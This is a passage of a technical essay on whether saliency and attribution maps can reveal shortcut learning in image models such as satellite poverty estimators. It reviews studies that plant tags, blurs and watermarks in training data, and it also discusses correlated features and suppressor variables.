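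For a poverty model, the list of suspected shortcuts could supply the segment names, and existing maps of buildings, roads and water could supply many of the outlines. This wouldn't help with haze or sensor differences, which have no outline.

### Why studies rank different features first

Studies don't agree much on the top features, though we might expect at least rough agreement if named attributions revealed what makes a place look rich.

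Goodman, Nolan and colleagues (2025), in *Equitable AI*, predicted the wealth index in Ghana with random forests, training separate models on households headed by men and by women. For both groups, the two most important features were the median brightness of night lights and the share of urban land. *Predicting Household Water Consumption Using Satellite and Street View Images* (2025), covering two Indian cities, ranked night lights as the most important feature, followed by population density and building floor area. Li, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Neighborhood Socioeconomic Status from Sky and Street*, combined satellite images and street photographs of Beijing to predict income, and building façades had the highest SHAP attribution.

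In *GeoReg*, Ahn, Han and colleagues (2025) estimated population rather than wealth, but they used the same 26 features in several countries, so the analyst's choice of features can't explain the differences between those countries.

| Study | Place and target | Candidate features | Ranked highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayush and colleagues | Uganda, consumption | 10 classes of object | Trucks |
| Goodman and colleagues | Ghana, wealth index | Over 50 measures of light, land, climate and access | Night lights, urban land |
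| *Predicting Household Water Consumption Using Satellite and Street View Images* | Two Indian cities, income and water use | Night lights, population, buildings, street views | Night lights, population density |
| Li and colleagues | Beijing, income | Satellite and street-view features | Façades, building density |
| Ahn and colleagues | South Korea, population | 26 features from images and maps | Night lights, distance to an airport |
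| Ahn and colleagues | Cambodia, population | The same 26 | Farmland, water |

Some of the disagreement may be real, since Cambodia is more agricultural than South Korea. But Ahn and colleagues trained their models on only three or five labelled regions at a time, so the weights are unreliable. They also asked a language model whether each feature should go up or down with population, and forced the weight to have that sign. A positive weight for night lights is therefore not evidence that brighter places have more people.

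Much of the rest comes from which features the researchers included. Trucks couldn't rank first in Ghana because nobody counted them there, and night lights couldn't rank first in Uganda because they weren't an input to the object model. Xu and colleagues didn't publish a ranking, but most of their ten or so features describe housing, such as the number of floors and the share of houses with tiled walls. Almost any ranking of those features would make housing look decisive. Their wealth index would add to this effect, because 10 of its 13 components also concern housing.

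A network that learns its own features avoids this problem, but those features have no names. In *Deep learning with satellite images enables high-resolution income estimation*, Abbate, Gasparini and colleagues (2026) trained a network on images of Buenos Aires without choosing any features and reached an R² of 0.88. They see this as an advantage, but it leaves no list of inputs to rank. *SatBLIP* (2026), which predicts social vulnerability from machine-written descriptions of satellite images, applies SHAP to the separate numbers in a feature vector. These numbers have no direct interpretation, as the researchers acknowledge, so a government could not use their ranking to learn whether the model relies on roofs or roads.

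Correlated features cause a different problem, because the data may not determine how to divide the credit. Suppose night lights and population always rise and fall together, and we measure both as distances from their averages. These three models make identical predictions:

$$f = 6 \cdot \text{lights}, \qquad f = 6 \cdot \text{population}, \qquad f = 3 \cdot \text{lights} + 3 \cdot \text{population}$$

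For a village one unit above average on both inputs, each model's estimate is 6 points above average. If SHAP treats the inputs as independent, it attributes 6 of those points to lights in the first model, none in the second and 3 in the third. We can't determine from the survey which model is right, so the one we get depends on the training method. Ridge regression selects the third because the sum of its squared weights, which ridge penalizes, is 3² + 3² = 18 instead of 36. A decision tree uses whichever feature happens to separate the training villages slightly better.

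Adding more versions of a feature can also lower its rank. If night lights get 12 points and buildings get 5, lights come first. If the analyst enters the mean, median and maximum brightness as three inputs and each gets 4 points, buildings come first, even though the model's predictions may not have changed. Goodman and colleagues started with several such versions of each measure, then dropped features that were less important and highly correlated with others, leaving nine. This makes the model simpler, but the remaining features take on the importance of those that were dropped. Night lights, urban land, population and distance to a major city were strongly correlated in Ghana because they all indicate where towns are. So the top ranking of night lights may mean only that the model separates town from country, which is one of the shortcuts to worry about if an aid programme covers only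 villages. Something similar may have happened in Uganda, where the importance of buildings could have been assigned to the vehicles parked beside them.

Small differences in rank deserve even less trust. In Ghana, rainfall ranked seventh for households headed by men and ninth for those headed by women. Goodman and colleagues suggest that men may depend more on cash crops, though they also say the difference in importance was small. Retraining the model on a slightly different sample of villages would show whether the order stays the same.

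Adding up the credit of correlated features before ranking them gives a more stable answer. In the three models above, lights and population together always get 6 points. However, the group needs a vaguer label, such as "signs of a town".

A model's accuracy doesn't necessarily depend on a feature that receives a large and stable share of the attribution. In Beijing, façades had an average absolute SHAP value of 0.38 for income, compared with 0.22 for building density. Street photographs show façades well, while satellite images mostly show roofs. Yet when Li and colleagues trained a model on satellite images alone, its average error for income was 7%, slightly lower than the 8% of the model that also used street photographs.

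## Testing attribution methods on models with planted shortcuts

Nobody knows which features the Beijing model relied on, so nobody can check whether the high score for façades is correct. All the maps in the poverty studies have the same problem.

Experimenters can test an attribution method by planting a shortcut in a model. They add an artificial cue to the training images, such as a white square on every picture of one class, and confirm that the trained network depends on it. Then they compute attribution maps and check whether the square stands out. They also compute maps for a network that ignores the square. If the square stands out there too, the method has given a false alarm. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) introduced an early benchmark of this kind and found some widely used methods more prone to false alarms than others.

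### A hospital tag, a stripe and a blur

Saliency maps are harder to use when you don't know what the shortcut might be. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this situation in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting knee arthritis from X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a tag that a hospital puts on its images.

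The researchers used three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five stages of bone development, grading knee arthritis, and recognising ten dog breeds. As the shortcut, they added a small text tag, vertical stripes, or a background blur to images from only one class. In the hand X-rays, for instance, they put the tag "MGH" on the pre-puberty images.

A network trained on such images might still ignore the tag, so they measured its reliance with a spurious score. For a tag planted in class j, it is

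$$SC = P\left[\hat{y}(x + \text{tag}) = j \mid \hat{y}(x) \neq j\right]$$

where ŷ is the network's answer. Suppose a network puts 160 untagged X-rays in classes other than pre-puberty. If pasting the tag onto them changes 144 answers to pre-puberty, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as relying on the shortcut if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. (Anyone who already suspects the tag can run this test on their own model, without computing a single map.)

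They then compared maps in three ways:

- **Known-signal detection** compares the shortcut network's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern** compares the maps that the shortcut network and a normal network give for the same untagged image. A high value is bad, because nothing in the map would alert the engineer.
- **False alarm** compares the two networks' maps of the same tagged image. A high value is again bad. A second version compares the normal network's map with the ideal tag-only map.

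The comparisons use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which takes two maps x and y and compares them one small window at a time:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)}$$

Here μ is the average value in a window, σ² the variance, σ_xy the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants. Identical maps score 1. Adebayo and colleagues read 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are their results for the hand X-rays:

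| Planted cue and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, false alarm against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known-signal detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
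| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, guided backpropagation most clearly. But maps from networks that ignored the tag were also fairly close to the ideal tag-only map, scoring only 0.09 to 0.21 lower than maps from networks that relied on it. With dog breeds, the difference nearly disappeared, and the plain gradient scored higher for networks that ignored the tag (0.76) than for networks that relied on it (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. Text has sharp edges and strong contrast, which might attract high scores whether or not the network uses it. *Feature salience* (2026) examines this explanation with watermarks.

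None of the attribution methods detected the blur shortcut, even on images that contained the blur. This suggests that they might also fail to reveal when a poverty model relies on haze.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern figures for the tag that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag. I find those figures harder to interpret. By their own scale, 0.35–0.39 is weak similarity, so for three of the four methods the two kinds of network gave rather different maps even without a tag in the picture. The difference could be a trace of the shortcut, or it could be chance, since two networks that start from different random weights may give different maps anyway. The engineer can't tell which, and has only one network's maps to look at.

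### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other kinds of explanation. The first, TCAV, measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user supplies. The user collects images with and without the concept, say a hospital tag, and trains a linear classifier to separate them by their activations in one layer of the network. The classifier's weights give a direction $\theta_c$. If h stands for the activations and $f_k$ for the score of class k, the sensitivity is

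$$\nabla_h f_k \cdot \theta_c$$

which is positive when moving towards "tag" raises the class score. This method detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but not the blur. They also tested only ordinary clinical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist. The scores for a shortcut network then looked much like those for a normal one.

The other kind ranks the training images by how much each one affects the network's error on a given test image. If the test image has a tag, tagged training images rise in the ranking, but someone first has to choose a tagged test image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) combines this idea with attribution maps. The experimenters added a patch to test images of ships, and the maps highlighted the patch more when it appeared more often in the training data.

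Adebayo and colleagues also tried finding the concepts automatically, by having a computer cut the images into segments and treating each segment as a candidate. The tag came out as a separate segment in only 25% of the images, and the approach didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

In the human study, 200 people examined dog-breed classifiers and rated how likely they were to recommend each one, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Only some participants knew beforehand that the model might rely on a spurious signal. The table gives the median ratings.

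| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both concept scores and a warning reliably rejected the bad models. The maps did help somewhat, since people who saw them without a warning gave the shortcut model a 3, while those who saw only predictions gave it a 4. But a 3 is the middle of the scale, which is still too high for a broken model. I find it more surprising that the warning didn't help the map users at all.

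Most of the participants were not specialists (51 of the 200 were machine learning researchers or practitioners). People who read such maps every week might do better, but they would still face the false alarms.

### Leaving the network only one thing to learn

A network with a spurious score of 0.9 may still use the rest of the image, so an ideal map that highlights only the tag is a bit too strict. MIT News' *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?* describes how Yilun Zhou, Serena Booth and two colleagues removed this uncertainty. They first altered the data to weaken every link between the original images and their labels. Then they added a new feature that predicted the label, such as a rectangle whose colour depended on the class.

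To see why this settles what the network uses, suppose there are two classes, equally common, and the original images contain no information about them. A network that recognises the new feature in a share q of the test images, and guesses on the others, has an accuracy of

$$q + \frac{1 - q}{2}$$

An accuracy of 95% then means that q is 0.9. The network has no other way to reach it.

Zhou and colleagues altered images in several ways, including blurring part of a picture, changing its brightness and adding a watermark. A perfect map would put nearly 100% of the attribution in the altered area, and a random one would put 50% there. No method came close to 100%, most barely reached 50%, and some did worse than random in certain cases. All of them were also better at showing that a watermark was present than that it was absent. A map of a poverty model may therefore be least useful where the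 model rates a village as poor because something is missing.

These results look much worse than those in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), where the planted cue was a small white marker in the top-left corner of every training picture of a car. On marked test images, the gradient map peaked on the marker 96% of the time, and the Grad-CAM map 100% of the time.

Part of the difference may come from how each test defines success. In an image of 32 by 32 pixels with a marker of 25 pixels, if each marker pixel scores 0.9 and each of the other 999 pixels scores 0.05, the peak is on the marker but the marker has only 31% of the total score. This map would pass the textbook's test but fail Zhou and colleagues' test. A person would probably notice the bright corner, so the textbook's measure is closer to how people use maps, but it also makes the maps look more precise than they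 are.

In the textbook's test on unmarked images, Grad-CAM's peak still landed in the empty corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for the gradient map. This is more hopeful than anything in Adebayo and colleagues' study, since a bright spot on an empty corner should raise suspicion. But it depends on the marker always being in the same place, where the network can learn to look for it, while gas flares and coastlines appear in different places from one satellite image to the next. The textbook's own caveat is that these tools work "only if you know to check".

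### A detector that learns from 140 networks

You need many networks with the shortcut and many without it to find out whether maps of clean images contain a trace of it. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) trained 100 networks with and 100 without for each of three shortcuts: a square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. The networks had to recognise shapes in two collections of computer-generated pictures, dSprites and 3dshapes.

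They then trained a second classifier, the detector, to decide from a single map whether the network behind it relied on the shortcut. They used maps from 70 networks of each kind for training and maps from the other 30 for testing. The detector's test accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The idea comes from information theory. Let X be a map and Y the fact to be guessed, "shortcut" or "no shortcut". With equal numbers of each, Y carries one bit of uncertainty, and the lowest average loss that any detector can reach is

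$$H(Y \mid X) = 1 - D_{JS}(P_1, P_0)$$

$P_1$ and $P_0$ are the distributions of maps from the two kinds of network, and $D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart they are. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The real detectors were usually too far from the ideal for their loss to be a good estimate, which is why Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead. These are the results for integrated gradients:

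| Shortcut | dSprites, all images | dSprites, clean images of other classes | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, clean images of other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The columns for clean images of other classes show the hard case, because these images neither contain the shortcut nor belong to the class in which the experimenters planted it. The detector still did better than chance every time, and on 3dshapes it was almost never wrong. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those 3dshapes maps that a person could have used.

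They also found a weakness in the earlier measures by scoring two invented explainers, one perfect and one that produces only noise. For known-signal detection, the perfect explainer got 1.000 and the useless one 0.965, so an SSIM of 0.65 means little until you know what noise would score in the same set-up. The noise may have scored so high because the map values were small enough for the constants in the SSIM formula to dominate, which pushes the score towards 1 for any pair of maps, but I haven't seen this confirmed. The detector's accuracy on the noise maps was 0.51, as it should be.

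I don't think this refutes Adebayo and colleagues. The detector has maps from 140 networks, each labelled by whether it relies on the shortcut, which the engineer lacks. Cardozo and colleagues also trained a separate set of networks for each kind of shortcut, so a detector trained on stripes was tested only on stripes. The shortcut was "unknown" in the sense that the detector wasn't given its location, but whoever built the training set knew what it was. You would likewise have to suspect that a model in Tanzania relies on the sea before you could build a detector for that shortcut.

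The study shows that a saliency map can contain information about a shortcut that people can't see. It is unclear how far this holds for images other than drawn shapes, and the large difference between the results on dSprites and 3dshapes suggests that it depends heavily on the images.

### Comparing three models to locate an invisible shortcut

Training 200 networks is impractical for most medical models. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) use only three in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. Their method, OSCAR, is for shortcuts that people can't easily see, such as signs of a patient's sex in a chest X-ray. Networks can detect sex from such images, and if most of the sick patients in the training data are women, a network may use the patient's sex to make its diagnosis.

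The researchers planted the shortcut by choosing which images to include, without drawing anything on them. For fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), they took 10,000 X-rays from the CheXpert collection: 4,975 of women with the condition, 4,975 of men without it, 25 of men with it, and 25 of women without it. They did much the same with hair colour and gender in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and with Alzheimer's disease and sex in the ADNI brain scans.

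OSCAR uses three models. The first is the model being audited, the second is trained on the same task with sex-balanced data, and the third is trained to predict sex. For each model, OSCAR divides every test image into regions, averages the attribution in each region, and ranks the regions from most to least important. Each region's median rank across all test images then forms the model's profile.

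If the audited model uses sex, its profile should resemble the sex model's. Some resemblance is innocent, because the lungs might matter for both tasks, so OSCAR removes whatever the balanced model can explain. With A for the audited model, B for the sex model and C for the balanced one, the partial correlation is

$$\rho_{AB \cdot C} = \frac{\rho_{AB} - \rho_{AC}\,\rho_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1 - \rho_{AC}^2)(1 - \rho_{BC}^2)}}$$

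Suppose A and B have a correlation of 0.6. If C has correlations of 0.8 with A and 0.75 with B, the partial correlation between A and B, controlling for C, is 0 because 0.6 − (0.8 × 0.75) = 0, so there is no sign of a shortcut. If C's correlations with A and B are both 0.5 instead, the partial correlation is 0.47.

The partial correlations were 0.85–0.97 for the photographs, 0.76–0.92 for the chest X-rays and 0.89 for the brain scans. More importantly, they fell as the researchers added exceptions to the training data, towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the photographs. A simpler check, whether sex can be read from the network's internal features, hardly distinguished the models, because a network can encode sex without using it. For one type of network on the photographs, the check scored 0.982 for the most biased model and 0.972 for the balanced one, where 1 is perfect.

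OSCAR also shows which regions contribute most. In the photographs, these included the lower part of the face. In the X-rays they were scattered, perhaps because breast tissue casts a shadow over much of the image. The researchers then weakened the signals from the suspicious regions inside the network and strengthened the others. For one network trained on the photographs, accuracy in the worst-served group rose from 21% to 75%, while shuffled versions of the same adjustment left it at 21% on average, which is good evidence that the regions mattered. On the X-rays, the adjustment raised accuracy in the worst-served group from 26% to 30% for one network and lowered it slightly for another.

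I'd be careful with the significance tests, because they shuffle the regions as if each were an independent observation. The maps come from Grad-CAM, which gives a 7 by 7 grid for a 224-pixel image on a standard ResNet-50. OSCAR enlarges this map and cuts it into as many as 784 blocks. With that many blocks, neighbouring ones are nearly copies of each other, so the p-values will be too small. The steady fall in the correlations is more convincing evidence.

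To use the method, people have to name the attribute the shortcut relates to and label it in every training image, though they needn't know what the shortcut looks like. They also need enough data to train a balanced model, and images that line up so that the same block shows roughly the same part of the body. For the Tanzanian model, the attribute could be "coastal or inland", with a second model trained on clusters in which coastal and inland areas are equally wealthy. Images of villages don't line up the way chest images do, so the regions would have to be land-cover classes instead of blocks.

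### Sensible maps and a shortcut nobody planted

If a map shows a shortcut, an obvious repair is to train the network until the map looks right. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this on small pictures of clothing pasted onto photographs. They planted a coloured square, a background that went with the class, or a colour cast over the whole image. Then they added a second term to the training loss:

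$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}$$

The second term penalises maps that highlight anything outside the clothing or don't match its outline. It raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer predicted the class rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures with everything but the clothing removed raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points, though it helped less with the colour cast, which also tints the clothing. A team that tunes a poverty model until its maps highlight roofs could improve the maps while leaving the model about as dependent on haze as before.

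Shortcuts that nobody planted can be as invisible as a planted blur. For *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector for AI-generated product photographs. It scored 0.9999 on held-out images, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.09. The real photographs were WebP files and the fakes were JPEG files. When the researchers converted the fakes to WebP, the score dropped to 0.7254.

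The researchers discovered this shortcut by re-encoding the files, not by using a saliency map. Their first fix failed because they converted only the fakes in the training data, so the new model learned to detect the conversion instead. When given fakes in their original format, it typically put the probability of a fake at 0.0004. Passing both real and fake files through the same final conversion worked much better.

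They then tested the maps by deleting the highlighted area and measuring the change in the detector's output. For comparison, they used maps made without the detector, such as random noise or a blob in the middle of the picture. On the first repaired detector, which classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, no method beat random noise. On the final one, 12 of 17 methods beat it for edited photographs and 8 for fully generated ones, but no variant of Grad-CAM beat it for both. This control is easy to run, and I'd like to see it in every poverty study that publishes a saliency map.

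SpRAy is the main candidate for finding a shortcut when there is no prior suspicion and no comparison model. It groups the saliency maps of many images into clusters, in the hope that one cluster will reveal an odd strategy. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested it on planted and real shortcuts. It struggled when the features were complex. It also struggled when very few images broke the pattern, which is the case when a shortcut is strong.

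Concept scores can also fail. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a shortcut at eleven strengths, from 0% to 100%. As a network relies more on the shortcut, the scores for real concepts should fall along with the network's accuracy on clean images. For one concept method on CelebA, the correlation between these scores and clean-image accuracy was −0.84, when it should have been strongly positive. The scores rose sharply just when the network could no longer do the task without the shortcut.

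### Which shortcuts a map can reveal

The tests disagree about individual methods, but fairly consistent conditions emerge from them.

| What the investigator has | Visible, local shortcut | Diffuse or invisible shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| One model and a specific suspicion | Maps often highlight it, but may also do so for a model that ignores it | Maps mostly miss it |
| One model and no suspicion | No reliable warning | No reliable warning |
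| A labelled attribute, a balanced model and a model of the attribute | Rank comparison detects and locates it | Rank comparison detects it, with a less precise location |
| Many models with and without the shortcut | A trained detector finds it | A trained detector finds it, usually less often |

Gas flares and the sea belong in the first row if someone has thought of them as possible shortcuts. Haze belongs in the same row, but in the column where maps mostly fail. Most published maps come from the second row, where a researcher has one finished wealth model and suspects no particular shortcut.

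Resolving the case in that row depends more on training a second model than on having a better saliency map. Training one is practical for poverty mapping, where the networks are small and a ridge regression on existing features takes little computing. It is harder to find survey data from enough poor coastal villages, or rich inland ones, to balance the training set. It's also unclear how well these results apply to wealth models, which output a number, because the tests used X-rays, photographs and drawn shapes, and nearly all the networks chose between classes. Planting a shortcut in a wealth model's own survey data would be a fairer test.

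## Why maps highlight features the model may not need

In the 2022 tests with planted shortcuts, attribution maps often highlighted a text tag even when the network ignored it. A map that highlights roofs in a Tanzanian village could be a false alarm of the same kind. The roofs may stand out because they contrast with the ground, because the model uses them only to correct for another input, or because the attribution method barely depends on what the network has learned.

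### Watermarks that carry no information

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues computed maps for an image classifier that told horses from cars, and the maps highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was more common in one class, so the classifier could use it, and the case became a prominent example of a map exposing a shortcut. *Feature salience*, by Benedict Clark and three colleagues, adds a comparison missing from that case, between maps made when a watermark is useful and maps made when it is useless.

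They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of this dataset. In the first, a translucent watermark appears on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it helps to tell the animals apart. In the second, it appears on half of each, so it doesn't help. The third has no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version and tested them on all three. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a network rates a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. Guessing would score 0.5.

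| Watermark in training | Tested on informative watermarks | Tested on uninformative watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Uninformative | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row learned a shortcut, since their score falls from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark is no longer correlated with dogs. The score of the networks in the second row does not fall. A method for finding shortcuts should distinguish these two groups.

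Clark and colleagues divided the average score of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole picture, so a value of 2 means that the watermark gets twice its share. Their methods included integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, and deconvolution, the forerunner of guided backpropagation. They also tested two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn. These are the values for cat pictures with a watermark:

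| Method | Informative in training | Uninformative in training | Absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Edge filter, no network | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Pixel brightness, no network | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Without a watermark, the same patch scored between about 1.0 and 1.2. The watermark's presence explained 45 to 67% of the variation in scores, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained 2 to 3%. Training explained more (8 to 31%) when the comparison included networks trained on pictures without watermarks, but this doesn't help find shortcuts, because the watermark scored highest in those networks.

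The 2 to 3% slightly understates the information in the maps, because half of the scores behind it come from pictures without a watermark. For integrated gradients, the watermark's presence explains 70% of the variation, so the 2% due to training is about 7% of the rest. Every method gave informative watermarks a slightly higher score on average. Someone could detect that difference with many networks of both kinds, but not with one network and a few maps. The difference might be larger for a network that depended entirely on the watermark. These networks still scored 0.86 without it, so they had learned a lot about the animals.

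### Edges and bright pixels

The edge filter in the table is a Laplace filter, which adds the values of a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own value. The result is zero where brightness is uniform and large, in absolute value, where it changes abruptly. The filter involves no network and no training, yet its output looks much like the attribution maps.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed with a one-layer network why gradients can behave like this. A simpler version has units that respond when brightness rises by more than 1 from one pixel to the next, and an output that adds up their responses:

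$$f = \sum_i \max(0,\; x_{i+1} - x_i - 1)$$

Suppose a row of pixels runs from soil onto a metal roof, with values of 2, 2, 8 and 8. Only the step from 2 to 8 activates a unit, so the gradient for the four pixels is 0, −1, 1 and 0. The map marks the edge of the roof even though the network is untrained.

Edges are only part of the explanation. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour values reversed, so that 1 stood for the darkest pixels instead of the brightest. The pictures, the networks' accuracy and the edge filter's output stayed essentially the same. But with gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the pale watermark now lowered the score of its area instead of raising it. Integrated gradients did the same for two of the three groups of networks. We would expect this from a method that multiplies by the distance from a baseline of zeros, because reversing the values brings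 pale pixels closer to zero.

In satellite images, metal roofs are often bright and sharply outlined, and paved roads form long edges. If the result for cats and dogs carries over, roofs and roads would stand out in saliency maps of almost any network, including one that relies on haze or soil colour. A map that highlights them would then be weak evidence that the model uses them. A thatched roof on dry ground or a dirt track through a field has little contrast, so it could also get a low score even if the model depends on it.

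The study is a limited guide to poverty models because it used one type of network with default settings and didn't include Grad-CAM, which scores coarse areas and has less opportunity to trace edges. Somani and Prasad, in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, also describe integrated gradients maps as edge-like. They found that Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, sometimes highlighted the darkened borders of photographs, so contrast can affect coarse maps too.

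A second experiment by Clark and colleagues, closer to the problem of haze, used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. They darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. Networks trained on these pictures scored 0.97 on similar ones but only 0.64 when lightness was no longer correlated with class. The researchers measured how much of the attribution went to lightness rather than to hue or saturation. For four of the five attribution methods, that share was higher for lightened pictures and lower for darkened ones, whether or not lightness had been informative in training. A saliency map could likewise give lightness a high score in an image of a hazy village even if the model doesn't rely on haze. The exception, deconvolution, behaved as a useful method should, giving lightness a somewhat higher share in altered pictures only when lightness had been informative.

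### Haze as a suppressor

A feature can also get a high score because the model does use it, though not as a sign of wealth. Suppose a model has two inputs. The first is a reading of the roofs, which combines a signal s that equals the village's wealth with an error h caused by haze. The second input is the haze alone, and haze is unrelated to wealth:

$$x_1 = s + h, \qquad x_2 = h$$

A weighted sum of the two inputs is

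$$f = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 = w_1 s + (w_1 + w_2)\,h$$

For this to equal s whatever the haze, $w_1$ has to be 1 and $w_1 + w_2$ has to be 0, so $w_2$ is −1. The best model subtracts the haze from the roof reading. Here are four villages, with scores measured against the average village:

| Village | Wealth | Roof reading x₁ | Haze x₂ | Estimate | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
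| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | +1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | +1 |
| D | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | +2 | −1 |

Haze alone predicts nothing, because poor and rich villages have the same average haze. The roof reading alone gives an R² of 0.5, and the two together give 1. If we ignore the signs, both inputs have an average score of 1, so haze looks as important as the roofs.

The haze input can also look more important than the roof reading. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives the best weights when the disturbance affects the two inputs unequally. If each unit of haze adds three units to the roof reading, the weights are 1 for the roof reading and −3 for haze. The paper warns that a clinician who sees that a model uses a patient's sex may wrongly conclude that sex is correlated with the disease, or even causes it. An aid agency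 could make the same mistake with a saliency map and conclude that hazy places are poor.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues calculated how a range of methods score two inputs whose noise is correlated. Plain gradients, SHAP, integrated gradients and LIME (which fits a simple model around a single example) all give a nonzero score to the suppressor, the input that has no statistical association with the target. The researchers consider this a failure because they call a feature important only if it has such an association.

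Others can reply that the scores are correct, because the model in the example does use haze. If haze rises by 1 and the roof reading stays the same, the estimate falls by 1. If every village gets the average haze of 1, the estimates become 0, 2, 2 and 4, and R² drops from 1 to 0. Wilming and colleagues show that the suppressor also appears important in tests that remove or shuffle an input. They argue that such tests should therefore not be used as a standard of correctness, but the result equally supports the view that the score describes the model accurately.

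Both sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether a score should describe the model or the world. People looking for shortcuts need to know both whether the model depends on haze, which the score correctly shows here, and whether the model treats haze as a sign of wealth, which the score can't show. Haze isn't a shortcut in this example, and removing it would make the model worse. In the watermark study, the networks trained on uninformative watermarks did equally well on pictures with and without them, so discarding such a network for "using" the watermark would gain nothing.

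A suppressor can still cause errors when conditions change. If a new satellite's haze reading is twice as high for the same haze, the second input becomes 2h and the estimate becomes s − h, which is too low wherever the air is hazy. So a high score for haze deserves attention whether haze is a shortcut or a suppressor, but a shortcut calls for different training data, while a suppressor may only need recalibrating.

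Some methods do give the suppressor zero. One of them, Pattern, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output:

$$a_j = \text{Cov}(x_j, f(x))$$

In the table, haze and the estimate have a covariance of zero. Pattern needs data from many villages as well as the model, because the weights alone don't show which inputs vary together. It also has the opposite weakness, because it gives a high score to an input the model ignores if that input rises and falls with the estimate. The two kinds of score are more useful together. For haze, a researcher can measure how hazy each survey image is and check whether haze correlates with the wealth index. If it doesn't, but the model's estimates change when haze does, haze is probably acting as a suppressor.

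### Maps of networks with random weights

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output down, until no learned weights remained. After each step they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. If a map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned.

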